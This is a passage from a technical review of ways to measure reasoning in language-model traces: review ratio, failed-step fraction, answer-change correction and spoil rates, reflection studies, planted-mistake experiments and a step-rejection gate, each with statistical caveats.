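To measure review, software first split each trace into chunks at phrases such as "wait", "alternatively" and "let me verify". Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, then labeled each chunk as progress or review, with the five chunks before it and the five after it as context. Progress produces information that later steps rely on. Review reads, checks, restates, deletes or goes back over existing material without moving the solution forward. The measure is

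review ratio = characters in review chunks / all characters in the trace.

In the invented trace, if each step is a chunk, 136 of 453 characters are review, so the ratio is 0.30.

To check Maverick's labels, the researchers labeled 30 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Their labels matched Maverick's on about 90 percent of the text. Maverick rarely labeled progress as review, but it missed about a sixth of the review text. It put 55 percent of the characters in review chunks, while the researchers put 64 percent there, so the published ratios are probably somewhat low. Since review makes up well over half of these traces, the ratio must include much text in which the model rejects nothing.

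For abandoned branches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a graph, with one node for each reasoning step and an arrow wherever one step used information from another. Claude colored successful steps blue and failed attempts pink. Then

failed-step fraction = failed steps / all steps.

A step counts as failed if it lies on a branch that the model abandoned, even if the step itself is correct, so the two steps of group addition in the invented trace would be failed steps. A trace can have a failed-step fraction of 0 and a wrong answer if the model never notices its mistake. Such traces may be common in some models. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that errors by R1-Distill-1.5B often arose early and spread through later steps that looked reasonable on their own.

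Claude's graph code always ran without errors, but the colors could still be wrong. Feng and colleagues checked the review labels against human judgments but report no comparable check for the failed labels. The fraction also gives every step the same weight, so a one-sentence dead end counts as much as one that runs for pages.

### What the two ratios predict

Feng and colleagues compared traces for the same question. For most models on both test sets, traces with a higher review ratio were less accurate, and so were longer traces.

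Claude 3.7 was the main exception. On mathematics, its traces with more review were more often correct. Some DeepSeek models also did better with more review on the easier HARP questions. Review is therefore not always harmful, and a score that rewards or penalizes it the same way in every model would be inaccurate for some of them.

For all ten models, including Claude, a higher failed-step fraction correlated with lower accuracy on both test sets. The correlation was clearest on the harder mathematics questions. On easy questions, a model can often recover from a poor start, so differences between traces matter less.

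A second statistical method, a logistic model that gives each question its own baseline chance of success, produced much the same pattern:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × measure + question effect.

The coefficient b shows how the odds change as the measure rises. Where an ordinary correlation was statistically significant, b was also significant and had the same sign.

With 2,000 independent traces, even a weak correlation of about 0.044 would pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold, so the consistency of the result across models is more persuasive than the number of significant results. Feng and colleagues tested each measure separately, so their results do not show how much the failed-step fraction adds once trace length is known.

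Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, is a possible confounder even when comparing traces for the same question. For most models, the 16 traces came from four temperature settings, and a higher temperature could produce both more abandoned branches and more errors. Temperature can't explain the whole result, because all of Claude's traces used one temperature and the failed-step fraction still predicted its accuracy.

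The other features tested predicted accuracy less well. Where the review text appeared depended mostly on the model's style. Whether the model gave a clear reason for a check, which seems important in human reasoning, had no consistent link with accuracy. The number of failed steps mattered, but how early the first one occurred hardly did.

Across models, average length and average review also had no consistent relationship with accuracy. Models with lower failed-step fractions tended to be more accurate, especially on GPQA-Diamond, but the comparison included only ten models.

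### Choosing traces with fewer failed steps

Feng and colleagues then tested whether they could use the measures to pick good answers. Each model generated 64 traces for every AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond question, and they kept the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction, the lowest review ratio or the shortest length. For Claude, they kept the trace with the highest review ratio instead of the lowest, in line with the earlier result.

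On AIME 2025, choosing the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over choosing at random. This method helped every model on both test sets. Choosing by length or review also helped most models, but usually less, and choosing the shortest trace did not help GPT-OSS-120B on AIME. Claude 3.7 drew all the graphs without seeing the correct answers, and it was the weakest of the tested models at mathematics, so the gains are unlikely to come from a stronger model solving the problems.

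The AIME gains are less precise than the published error bars suggest. The test has only 30 problems, so a gain of 5 to 13 points is about one and a half to four problems. The error bars come from resampling the 64 traces for each problem, so they don't include the uncertainty from having so few problems. The comparison also omits majority voting, which doesn't require a judge to read 64 long traces.

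In a repeat on 180 HARP questions, the gains held for Claude, Grok and DeepSeek-R1, but choosing Qwen's shortest or least review-heavy trace reduced its accuracy to zero. The researchers suspect that Qwen had seen these problems in training, but that explanation seems incomplete because a model that has memorized an answer should usually get it right. Some of Qwen's traces may have been empty or broken, and a rule that prefers short traces would choose those first.

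The selection test shows only that the measure is useful for prediction, although the paper describes it as causal evidence. The test changes only which trace the user keeps, and a poor choice of method at the start could cause both the failed branches and the wrong answer.

### Removing failed branches

In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues edited 80 incorrect HARP traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B. They cut each trace off after a failed branch and had the model continue from there eight times. They then repeated this with the branch removed, and again with the branch replaced by a short summary. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

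| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Summary in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The researchers conclude that a failed branch influences the model even after the model has left it. In three of the four rows, summarizing the branch gave most of the benefit of removing it, so most of the harm there came from the full text rather than from knowing that the approach had failed. For GPT-OSS-120B's first failed branch, however, the summary helped by only 1.5 points.

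This is much better evidence of causation than the selection test, because the text changes while the question and model stay the same. Any wrong trace would improve somewhat after a fresh start, but the versions that keep the branch control for that.

The main weakness is that every edited trace had ended in a wrong answer. Each one probably contained a harmful step, and deleting any text could remove it. Suppose each wrong trace has ten steps and one fatal mistake, equally likely to be at any step. Continuations always fail if the retained text contains the mistake and succeed 40 percent of the time otherwise. Keeping six steps avoids the mistake in 40 percent of traces, so overall accuracy is 16 percent. Keeping only three avoids it in 70 percent and raises accuracy to 28 percent, a 12-point gain whether or not the deleted steps belonged to a failed branch.

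The published figures fit this explanation as well as the researchers' own. When the failed branch was kept, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 20.9 percent if the trace was cut after the first failed branch and 9.7 percent if it was cut after the last. The later cut retains more failed branches, but it also retains more of a trace that is known to end in a wrong answer. Deleting an equally long passage of successful steps would help separate the two explanations.

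Another check would be to remove failed attempts from correct traces. If failed attempts help the model by showing what not to try, removing them should sometimes lower accuracy. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026 with the same causal conclusion, and its abstract mentions neither control.

Guo and colleagues ran the closest available test of both correct and incorrect reasoning. They found points in rebus traces where a model had identified a conflict with its current answer. They then had the model continue from each point with either all its earlier reasoning or only the puzzle, the task and a standard statement of the evidence and the conflict.

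| Model, when its candidate was wrong | Kept the wrong candidate: history retained → removed (%) | Reached the right answer: history retained → removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (60 cases) | 56.7 → 25.0 | 10.0 → 18.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (44 cases) | 47.7 → 9.1 | 11.4 → 15.9 |

Removing the history made both models give up wrong candidates much more often, which supports the idea that earlier text hinders a model. But one model reached the right answer in only five more cases, and the other in only two more. When the candidate was already correct, removing the history led to more errors. Guo and colleagues removed all the earlier reasoning rather than a failed branch, so this is not a direct replication. Their results do show why testing only wrong traces can make deletion look safer than it is.

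### Whether the model was right to abandon a branch

The failed-step fraction counts every abandoned branch the same way, whether the model was right to leave a hopeless approach or wrong to leave a promising one. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases on logic puzzles, a planning test and the 24 Game, in which the player combines numbers to make 24. On these tasks, a program can check whether a correct solution is still reachable from any point in the trace.

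Other researchers use words such as "alternatively" to detect models that give up on an approach too soon. In a first check of these words, half of the steps they flagged abandoned a branch of reasoning that could no longer succeed. Discouraging such words would therefore suppress justified changes of direction as often as premature ones.

They then compared traces of the same length on the same task. When Qwen3-8B abandoned a hypothesis that could still succeed, its odds of ending with a wrong answer rather than a right one were only 1.07 times as high as in other traces. When it rejected such a hypothesis for a false reason, they were 0.87 times as high. These mistakes did waste effort. The part of the trace affected by an abandonment typically made up 21 percent of the trace's tokens, and the part affected by a false rejection made up 38 percent. The model usually still found the answer,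 by returning to the hypothesis or by another route.

Li and colleagues also found traces in which the model kept reasoning from a hypothesis it had already rejected. This looks like the lingering influence that Feng and colleagues describe. These traces had 1.42 times the odds of running out of tokens before finishing, but lower odds of a wrong answer when they finished.

These results weaken the idea that abandoned branches generally lead to wrong answers, but they come from one small model on puzzles with a limited number of possible moves, while Feng and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics and science. Premature abandonment is also hard to recognize. Expert reviewers confirmed only 32 percent of the steps that ARBOR flagged for it, partly because the text rarely shows whether a branch could have succeeded.

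Other work on reasoning graphs suggests that models can explore and still succeed. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that correct traces often branched early, as the model divided the task into parts, while incorrect ones more often followed a single line. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) graphed two Qwen3-235B traces for the same grid puzzle. Both reached the solution, although one was focused and the other wandered through many claims it never used.

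In their method, a program checks each verifiable claim against the puzzle, which avoids one weakness of Claude's colored graphs. Traces whose reasoning was more concentrated on the solution tended to contain more correct claims. But one of their measures, the share of the graph that supports the solution, can be calculated only for solved puzzles, so it describes how directly a model reached the solution and can't be used to predict whether a model will succeed.

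### When the rejections occur

A single rate also doesn't show where in the trace the rejections fall. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 AIME problems. With thinking turned off, the same model gave each line a backtracking score up to 100, with higher scores for more serious reversals. Nobody checked these scores against human labels.

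The presence of a backtrack was a poor sign that a trace was wrong. At a low threshold, at least 93 percent of correct traces and nearly all wrong traces had one. The first backtrack usually came earlier in correct traces than in wrong ones. Correct and wrong traces differed more near the end. In the last twentieth of the AIME 2024 traces, backtracks made up 4 to 5 percent of lines in correct traces and 21 to 25 percent in wrong ones.

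An early correction can fix a model's reasoning, but a model that is still reversing itself at the end has probably not found a stable solution. What the model does after a reversal may also matter. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) found that backtracking followed by a new strategy was 1.5 times as common in correct traces. But Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi pooled different problems when they compared right and wrong traces. Harder problems could cause both late reversals and errors, and any wrong traces that ran out of space would also tend to end mid-revision.

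They also counted bursts, groups of two or more backtracks that each begin within 500 words of the previous one. At a low threshold, correct AIME 2024 traces averaged 1.90 bursts and wrong ones 4.78. But the median length of wrong traces was 14,898 words, compared with 5,752 for correct ones. Dividing the average number of bursts by the median length gives about 0.33 bursts per 1,000 words for correct traces and 0.32 for wrong ones, so length accounts for nearly all of the difference in burst counts. At a higher threshold the rates are 0.21 and 0.27, a modest difference that length does not explain.

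A length limit filtered finished traces at least as well as a filter based on bursts. On AIME 2024, discarding traces over 10,000 words removed 39 percent of them and left an accuracy of 82.9 percent, while the burst filter removed 47 percent and left an accuracy of 77.8 percent. On AIME 2025, both methods left an accuracy of 68.0 percent, but the length limit discarded fewer traces. The burst filter did better only against stricter limits, such as 8,000 words, which also discarded many of the longer correct traces.

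## Whether changing an answer mid-trace corrects mistakes

A changed answer is easier to evaluate than a "wait" or an abandoned branch, because an answer key shows whether the old and new answers are right. A self-rejection rate counts a change the same way whether it corrects a mistake, replaces a right answer with a wrong one, or replaces one wrong answer with another.

### How changes affect accuracy

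Let p be the share of questions on which the model's first candidate answer is right. Let c be the chance that a wrong first answer has become right by the end of the trace, and d the chance that a right first answer has become wrong. Corrections add (1 − p)c to the model's accuracy and spoiled answers subtract pd, so

final accuracy = p + (1 − p)c − pd.

Suppose p is 0.6 and the model's final answer differs from its first on 10 percent of questions. The table shows four ways this could happen.

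| c | d | Corrected (% of questions) | Spoiled (% of questions) | Wrong to wrong (% of questions) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.125 | 0.083 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

Answers change at the same rate in every row, but final accuracy ranges from 50 to 70 percent, so the rate alone can't show whether the changes help.

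Changing answers raises accuracy only if c / d is greater than p / (1 − p), where p is the share of initial answers that are right, c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and d is the share of right answers it spoils. When p is 0.6, c must be more than 1.5 times d. When p is 0.9, c must be more than nine times d, because the model has few wrong answers to correct.

The formula compares only the first and last answers, so changes that cancel out don't affect it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) used truncation tests and found that, on multiple-choice and numerical questions, the model changed its answer about three times per trace and returned to the earlier answer within a few steps each time. A count of every change would be high for such a trace even if its first and last answers were identical.

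### Measuring corrections and spoiled answers separately

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived the same formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, where they call c the "critique score" and 1 − d the "confidence level". They asked 11 ordinary models each question twice, letting the model revise its answer the second time. The models revised finished answers rather than changing them mid-trace, but this setup makes both rates easy to measure.

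On GSM8K, Llama3-8B corrected 44.9 percent of its wrong answers and changed 8.3 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 71.0 to 78.1 percent. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9 percent of its wrong answers and changed only 3.2 percent of its right ones to wrong, but its accuracy fell from 93.6 to 92.1 percent. Nearly all its answers were right to begin with, so even that small percentage was more answers than it corrected.

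The prompt also affects how often a model changes its answer. Yang and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and compared a prompt that only repeated the question with one that encouraged the model to look for errors. The second prompt raised c from 29.8 to 62.3 percent and d from 14.0 to 45.4 percent. By the formula, the share of answers the model changed rose from about 20 to 52 percent, and its final accuracy fell from about 65 to 57 percent. A prompt that emphasized confidence lowered both c and d.

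*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to repeated rounds of revision, on the assumption that c and d stay constant. Accuracy then moves toward the level at which corrections and spoiled answers cancel out:

long-run accuracy = c / (c + d).

At the GSM8K rates above, accuracy under repeated revision would level off at about 84 percent for Llama3-8B and about 88 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. Revision would improve Llama3-8B's accuracy, which starts below 84 percent, and lower GPT-4 Turbo's, which starts above 88 percent.

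Revision can raise a model's overall accuracy while making many correct answers wrong. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 wrong answers on GSM8K and changed 44 correct ones to wrong, raising its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. Those 44 were 19.1 percent of the answers it first got right. On BoolQ, the larger Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 correct ones to wrong.

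Those GSM8K figures imply that Llama-3.1-8B got only about 17 percent of the questions right on its first attempt. The older Llama3-8B got 71 percent in Yang and colleagues' test, so many of the newer model's first answers may have been marked wrong for something other than bad reasoning, such as a format the scoring program could not read. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) argues that this problem accounts for most apparent self-correction in small and mid-sized models and can create false losses as well as false gains.

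Formatting can also mislead evaluators of reasoning models. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined the checks that DeepSeek-R1 makes after reaching an answer. Only five failed answers became correct after these checks, and in all five the model had fixed the format rather than the logic.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that revision improved on ordinary prompting, most consistently on tasks whose answers are easy to check. This fits the formula, because a model that can recognize a wrong answer can raise c without raising d.

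### Reflections that mostly confirm

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured answer changes within the traces of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 traces for questions from five mathematics tests, including AIME and MATH-500. An LLM judge extracted every candidate answer from each trace, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. Human reviewers accepted 94 percent of the judge's extractions in a sample of 100 traces.

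The study defines a reflection as the text between two successive candidate answers. A reflection is confirmatory if both answers are right or the model repeats the same wrong answer, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. More than 90 percent of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2 percent were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

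The 2 percent figure is the share of all reflections that correct a wrong answer. Many reflections follow a right answer, where there is nothing to correct, so the share of mistakes that models correct can be higher than 2 percent. The 100 traces in the human check contained 426 candidate answers, or one first answer and about 3.3 reflections per trace. Suppose 100 such traces have 80 right first answers and 20 wrong ones, and the model corrects four of the 20. The model has corrected 20 percent of its wrong first answers, but only 1.2 percent of its reflections are corrective.

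The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of the real rate. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.7 percent across the five tests. If reflection added between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points, as it did for the models in the study, the net gain would equal 8 to 19 percent of its wrong first answers. c must be at least that high, because the net gain already subtracts any right answers the model changed to wrong ones.

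Kang and colleagues also tested what happens without the later reflections. They trained a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's thinking as soon as it gave a candidate answer. This cut token use by 29.9 percent and lowered average accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 percent, which means about a quarter more wrong answers. They also tried using a second small model to pick out questions that seemed to need more reflection, and let the thinking on those run to the third candidate answer. Accuracy was then 81.8 percent, with token use 24.5 percent lower than with full thinking.

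The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. On MATH-500, they produced a first candidate answer early and then returned to it repeatedly. On AIME, more of the trace came before the first candidate answer. A high reflection count in these models may therefore indicate an easy question, although a long trace usually indicates a hard one.

### What models learn from traces with more reflections

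Training on traces with many reflections improves models, but apparently not by teaching them to correct mistakes. Kang and colleagues collected traces that ended correctly and contained the right answer more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting each trace after its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest traces covered only about half as many questions as the set with the shortest. They then trained two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each set.

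Models trained on traces with six candidate answers were 4.05 percentage points more accurate, on average, than models trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. Later corrections accounted for only 0.3, even though the models trained on longer traces wrote 5,636 more tokens after their first answer. The researchers suggest that the extra reflections showed the models several ways to solve the same problem.

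These training traces repeated a right answer many times, so they may have contained few corrections to learn from. To address this objection, the researchers ran a second experiment with about 6,000 problems, each of which had one trace that corrected a mistake and another that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of problems for which they used the correcting trace from 0 to 100 percent.

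The share made little difference. Accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points for either model, with no clear trend. The chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one stayed between 3.6 and 5.9 percent. This rate is closer to c than the share of corrective reflections is, because its denominator is wrong candidates. c would still be higher, because a model that writes several more candidates has several chances to correct the first.

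Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models. It raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one. The gain from later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. If a model becomes more accurate and more self-critical during training, the self-criticism may not be what made it more accurate.

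### Changes of strategy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied changes of strategy instead of changes of answer. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, and collected more than a million traces at different points in training. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles out of the way of a target car. GPT-4o labeled a trace as containing a shift if the model explicitly reconsidered and then changed its approach.

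Only 6.31 percent of traces contained a shift. The smallest model was correct in 2.57 percent of traces with a shift and 16.44 percent of traces without one. Most of that gap comes from pooling the three tasks, because about 83 percent of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

The separate results for each task are more informative. The table also includes two larger models that the researchers tested but did not train.

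| Model and task | Traces with a shift (%) | Accuracy without a shift (%) | Accuracy with a shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7 | 32.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5 | 66.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0 | 45.7 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5 | 65.8 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0 | 54.3 | 20.4 |

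On mathematics, traces with a shift were much less accurate in every model, but this comparison is across different questions. When the researchers controlled for the question, the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. Differences in question difficulty explained more than half of the gap, but a real difference remained. On crosswords, the apparent advantage of shifts fell from about 11 points to 3, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

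The DeepSeek-R1 result is doubtful. The model scored about 54 percent on MATH-500, while a much smaller model derived from it reached 92 percent in other tests, so a short token limit or strict scoring may have lowered the larger model's score. The paper also says that DeepSeek-R1 shifts 0 to 0.25 percent of the time, which conflicts with the 5.0 percent in the table. The study's best evidence concerns models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger reasoning models may shift more productively.

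Changing strategy did not reliably help models, even when they were unsure. The researchers measured uncertainty using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Among the most uncertain fifth of the mathematics traces, those in which the model changed strategy were 7.4 points less accurate than the rest. That difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the question, so changing strategy under uncertainty may be harmless.

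### Prompting the model to reconsider

Asking the model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to reconsider on its own. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran Qwen2.5-1.5B a second time on every question with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. This gain of 8.41 points is the average over all 320,000 pairs of mathematics responses, including those with low uncertainty. The abstract links the improvement to high uncertainty, and the gain was larger among the uncertain responses.

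The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. Given the model's starting accuracy, c (the share of wrong answers corrected) and d (the share of right answers spoiled) are both about 23 percent. Accuracy rose only because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, the cue would lower the accuracy of a model that started above about 50 percent.

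A fresh attempt without the cue would have the same average accuracy as the first, so a second try alone doesn't explain the gain. The model may have reasoned better on the second pass. But the scoring required the final answer to match the answer key almost exactly, so the cue may also have led the model to write some answers in a form more likely to be accepted. On crosswords, the second pass corrected 5,380 answers but made 5,004 correct ones wrong, for a gain of only 0.45 points.

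Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, had reasoning models reconsider finished solutions to 90 AIME problems over 40 rounds. In each round, they removed the final answer and added "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model assigned the higher probability.

Accuracy fell steadily for R1-Distill-1.5B and the 2024 version of QwQ, both of which spoiled more answers than they corrected. It rose at first and then fluctuated for two larger R1-Distill models and LIMO, another open reasoning model. For these three, successful corrections stopped increasing after about 10 rounds. This roughly matches the formula for repeated revision, in which each model moves toward its own limit.

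For every model, fewer than 10 percent of answers went from wrong to right. Models often kept their original wrong answer. The 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model did so in 72 percent of cases, but QwQ did so in only 32 percent. If these percentages have the same denominator, QwQ must have replaced one wrong answer with another more than half of the time. Although QwQ gave up wrong answers most often of the five models, revision still made it less accurate.

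The rates c and d don't distinguish repeating a mistake from making a new one, so *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) also reports the chance that a model repeats the same wrong answer at its next attempt.

Zeng and colleagues wanted to study revisions inside the original traces, but found it hard to separate a first solution from the revisions that followed. So they instead tested extra revisions at the point where the model would otherwise have stopped. Revisions that a model starts on its own may work better.

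### Recovering from planted mistakes

Researchers can test correction more directly by putting a mistake into the trace. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, took correct written solutions to AIME problems and deleted the sentences that stated the answer. In one version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it remained in the working. They gave each version to the model as the start of its own trace, followed by "Alternatively", and let it continue.

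| Model | Final accuracy after a correct start (%) | Final accuracy after an altered start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 |

The last column is a direct estimate of c, and 100 minus the middle column gives d. Qwen3-8B reconsidered more readily than the smaller model, so it corrected more of the planted mistakes but also abandoned more of the correct starts (28.6 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the smaller model). It wrote about 8,000 tokens per question, while the smaller model wrote about 1,000.

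These starts are unusual because the argument is sound until a number is wrong. In the same paper, Liao and colleagues also split natural traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at the word "Alternatively" and forced an answer after the first part. When that answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40 percent lower on average. The gap appeared on easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it. A model that starts badly often fails to recover, even when it tries alternatives.

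In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted four kinds of text at the start of a trace: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and an incorrect solution to the actual question. They tested R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming.

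When asked to judge the text, most of the models could tell that the first three kinds were unhelpful, but they found it much harder to recognize a wrong solution. All four kinds, even the ones they could recognize, lowered accuracy when the models had to continue from them, by as much as 92 percent of the original score. After a short passage about an unrelated question, the smallest model was about 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

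The researchers read 30 traces in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after such a passage. In 29 of them, the model paused at least once to reconsider, but it only checked details within the unrelated problem. In 16 of 30 successes, it paused and noted that it was solving the wrong problem. Counting reflection markers would detect reconsideration in nearly all the failures but would not show what the model had reconsidered.

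Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text helped most when the text was a wrong solution or a complete solution to the altered question. In those cases, accuracy rose by 15 to 34 percentage points, but still reached at most about half of the model's accuracy without planted text. A general instruction to find and correct mistakes made almost no difference. These experiments are harsher than ordinary use because the models had to continue from text they would probably not have written.

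### Moving between wrong answers

Some traces contain many changes because the model never finds a right answer to settle on. *LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems that require carrying out an algorithm step by step. The researchers asked GPT-5 to read QwQ's traces on the easiest level and count harmful oscillations, distinguishing them from genuine corrections. In a harmful oscillation, the model moves from one wrong result to another, returns to a result it has already rejected, or repeats a check without making progress.

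Successful traces averaged 0.2 harmful oscillations and failed ones averaged 1.03. The definition of a harmful oscillation makes some difference likely, because a trace that never reaches the right answer has more chances to switch between wrong ones. Failed traces were also much longer. Ding and colleagues do not report a rate per token or compare traces for the same question, so trace length and question difficulty could explain part of the gap.

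*AbductionBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks where models must give the best explanation of some evidence. Across eight models, incorrect traces contained more backtracking and uncertainty around their midpoint than correct ones.

Failed traces can also contain too little exploration. In a word-search task, QwQ had to find a word by following a path through a grid of letters. It found only 4.9 distinct paths per trace on average and kept returning to ones it had already tried. It rejected paths often but did not use the rejections to choose a new direction, so its rejection count would be high even though its search was narrow.

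### Rejecting a step before it enters the trace

The strongest evidence that more rejection can improve reasoning comes from a system in which rejected steps disappear. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, built a method called Self-Step Rejection. It adds a gate that decides whether each new step may join the trace:

1. The model writes one step of up to 2,048 tokens.
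2. The gate reads the question, the trace so far and the new step, and gives the step a score.
3. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the step joins the trace.
4. Otherwise the software deletes the step, and the model writes another from the same point.

The model gets at most eight attempts at each step and 12 rejections per problem. If all eight attempts fail, the software keeps the one with the highest score.

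The gate is a small set of extra weights added to the model. The software switches these weights on only for scoring, so they do not change how the model writes. The score compares the model's probabilities for "+" and "−" as the next token. In this sense the model rejects its own work, although it had to be trained on examples to do so.

Those examples came from measuring how recoverable a trace was. The researchers stopped traces at successive points, had the model finish from each point 8 to 16 times, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They labeled a step as bad if it was the first to bring this success rate clearly below 70 percent of its value at the start of the problem. They did not label later steps, which might look bad only because of the earlier bad step. The gate also learned from pairs of good and bad steps written from the same point, so it could not succeed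 just by recognizing hard questions. A final round of training rewarded decisions that led to right answers.

The researchers tested the method on 293 competition problems from five sets. The table shows Qwen3-14B's average accuracy across the sets at different target rejection rates, which the researchers controlled by adjusting the gate's threshold.

| Target share of steps rejected (%) | Accuracy (%) | Extra tokens compared with no gate (%) |
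|---|---|---|
| No gate | 54.5 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 60.3 | 7 |
| 12.5 | 62.1 | 14 |
| 17.8 | 64.6 | 21 |
| 22 | 64.6 | 27 |
| 30 | 64.7 | 37 |

Accuracy rose with the target rejection rate up to 17.8 percent, then leveled off. The first rejections helped accuracy most. A target of 7.5 percent added 5.8 points over the model without a gate, and raising the target to 17.8 percent added another 4.3. At that higher target, the actual rate was 21.0 percent, or about two rejected steps per problem.

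Random rejection left this model's accuracy at 54.5 percent and used 1.14 times as many tokens as no gate. This is expected, since the replacement for a randomly chosen step is, on average, no better than the original. Random rejection raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered that of an 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model by 4.2 points, but three of the five sets have only 30 to 33 problems, so either change could be chance. The trained gate raised accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 points across all three models.

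The leveling off probably has the same cause. Most steps that a model writes from a given point are good. In one set of 27 alternatives, the median step left a 94 percent chance of reaching the right final answer, and only two steps left a chance of 50 percent or less. Once the gate has removed the few bad steps, lowering the tolerance further mostly replaces good steps with other good ones and uses more tokens.

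When Xiong and colleagues trained the gate to treat every step after the damage as bad, token use rose to 1.62 times the baseline and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent. Accuracy also depended on step size. With the target rate fixed at 17.8 percent, accuracy was 64.6 percent for steps of up to 2,048 tokens but only 54.4 percent for steps of up to 512, about the same as with no gate.

In one example, a 2025 AIME problem about filling a grid with numbers, the gate rejected two of Qwen3-14B's steps. The first assumed a rule that was not in the question, and its replacement used only the stated rules. The other left the counting unfinished. The model reached the right answer, 81, but got the problem wrong when it ran without the gate.

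When an ordinary reasoning model writes "wait" and changes direction, the rejected text stays in its trace and can still influence what follows. Self-Step Rejection deletes that text, much as Feng and colleagues deleted failed branches by hand. An evaluator who counted self-rejections in the finished trace would therefore miss all of the gate's rejections. The 17.8 percent target is a share of all steps written, including deleted ones, so it is not comparable with a count of changed answers or abandoned branches in an ordinary trace.

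## Deep-thinking ratio: measuring effort inside the model

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens for which the model's prediction settles only in its last few layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues at the University of Virginia and Google, introduced the measure in February 2026. Unlike length, review and rejection, which are properties of the text a model writes, it measures how the model arrives at each token. It has little in common with the similarly named thinking ratio, which only compares lengths.

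### Predictions from intermediate layers

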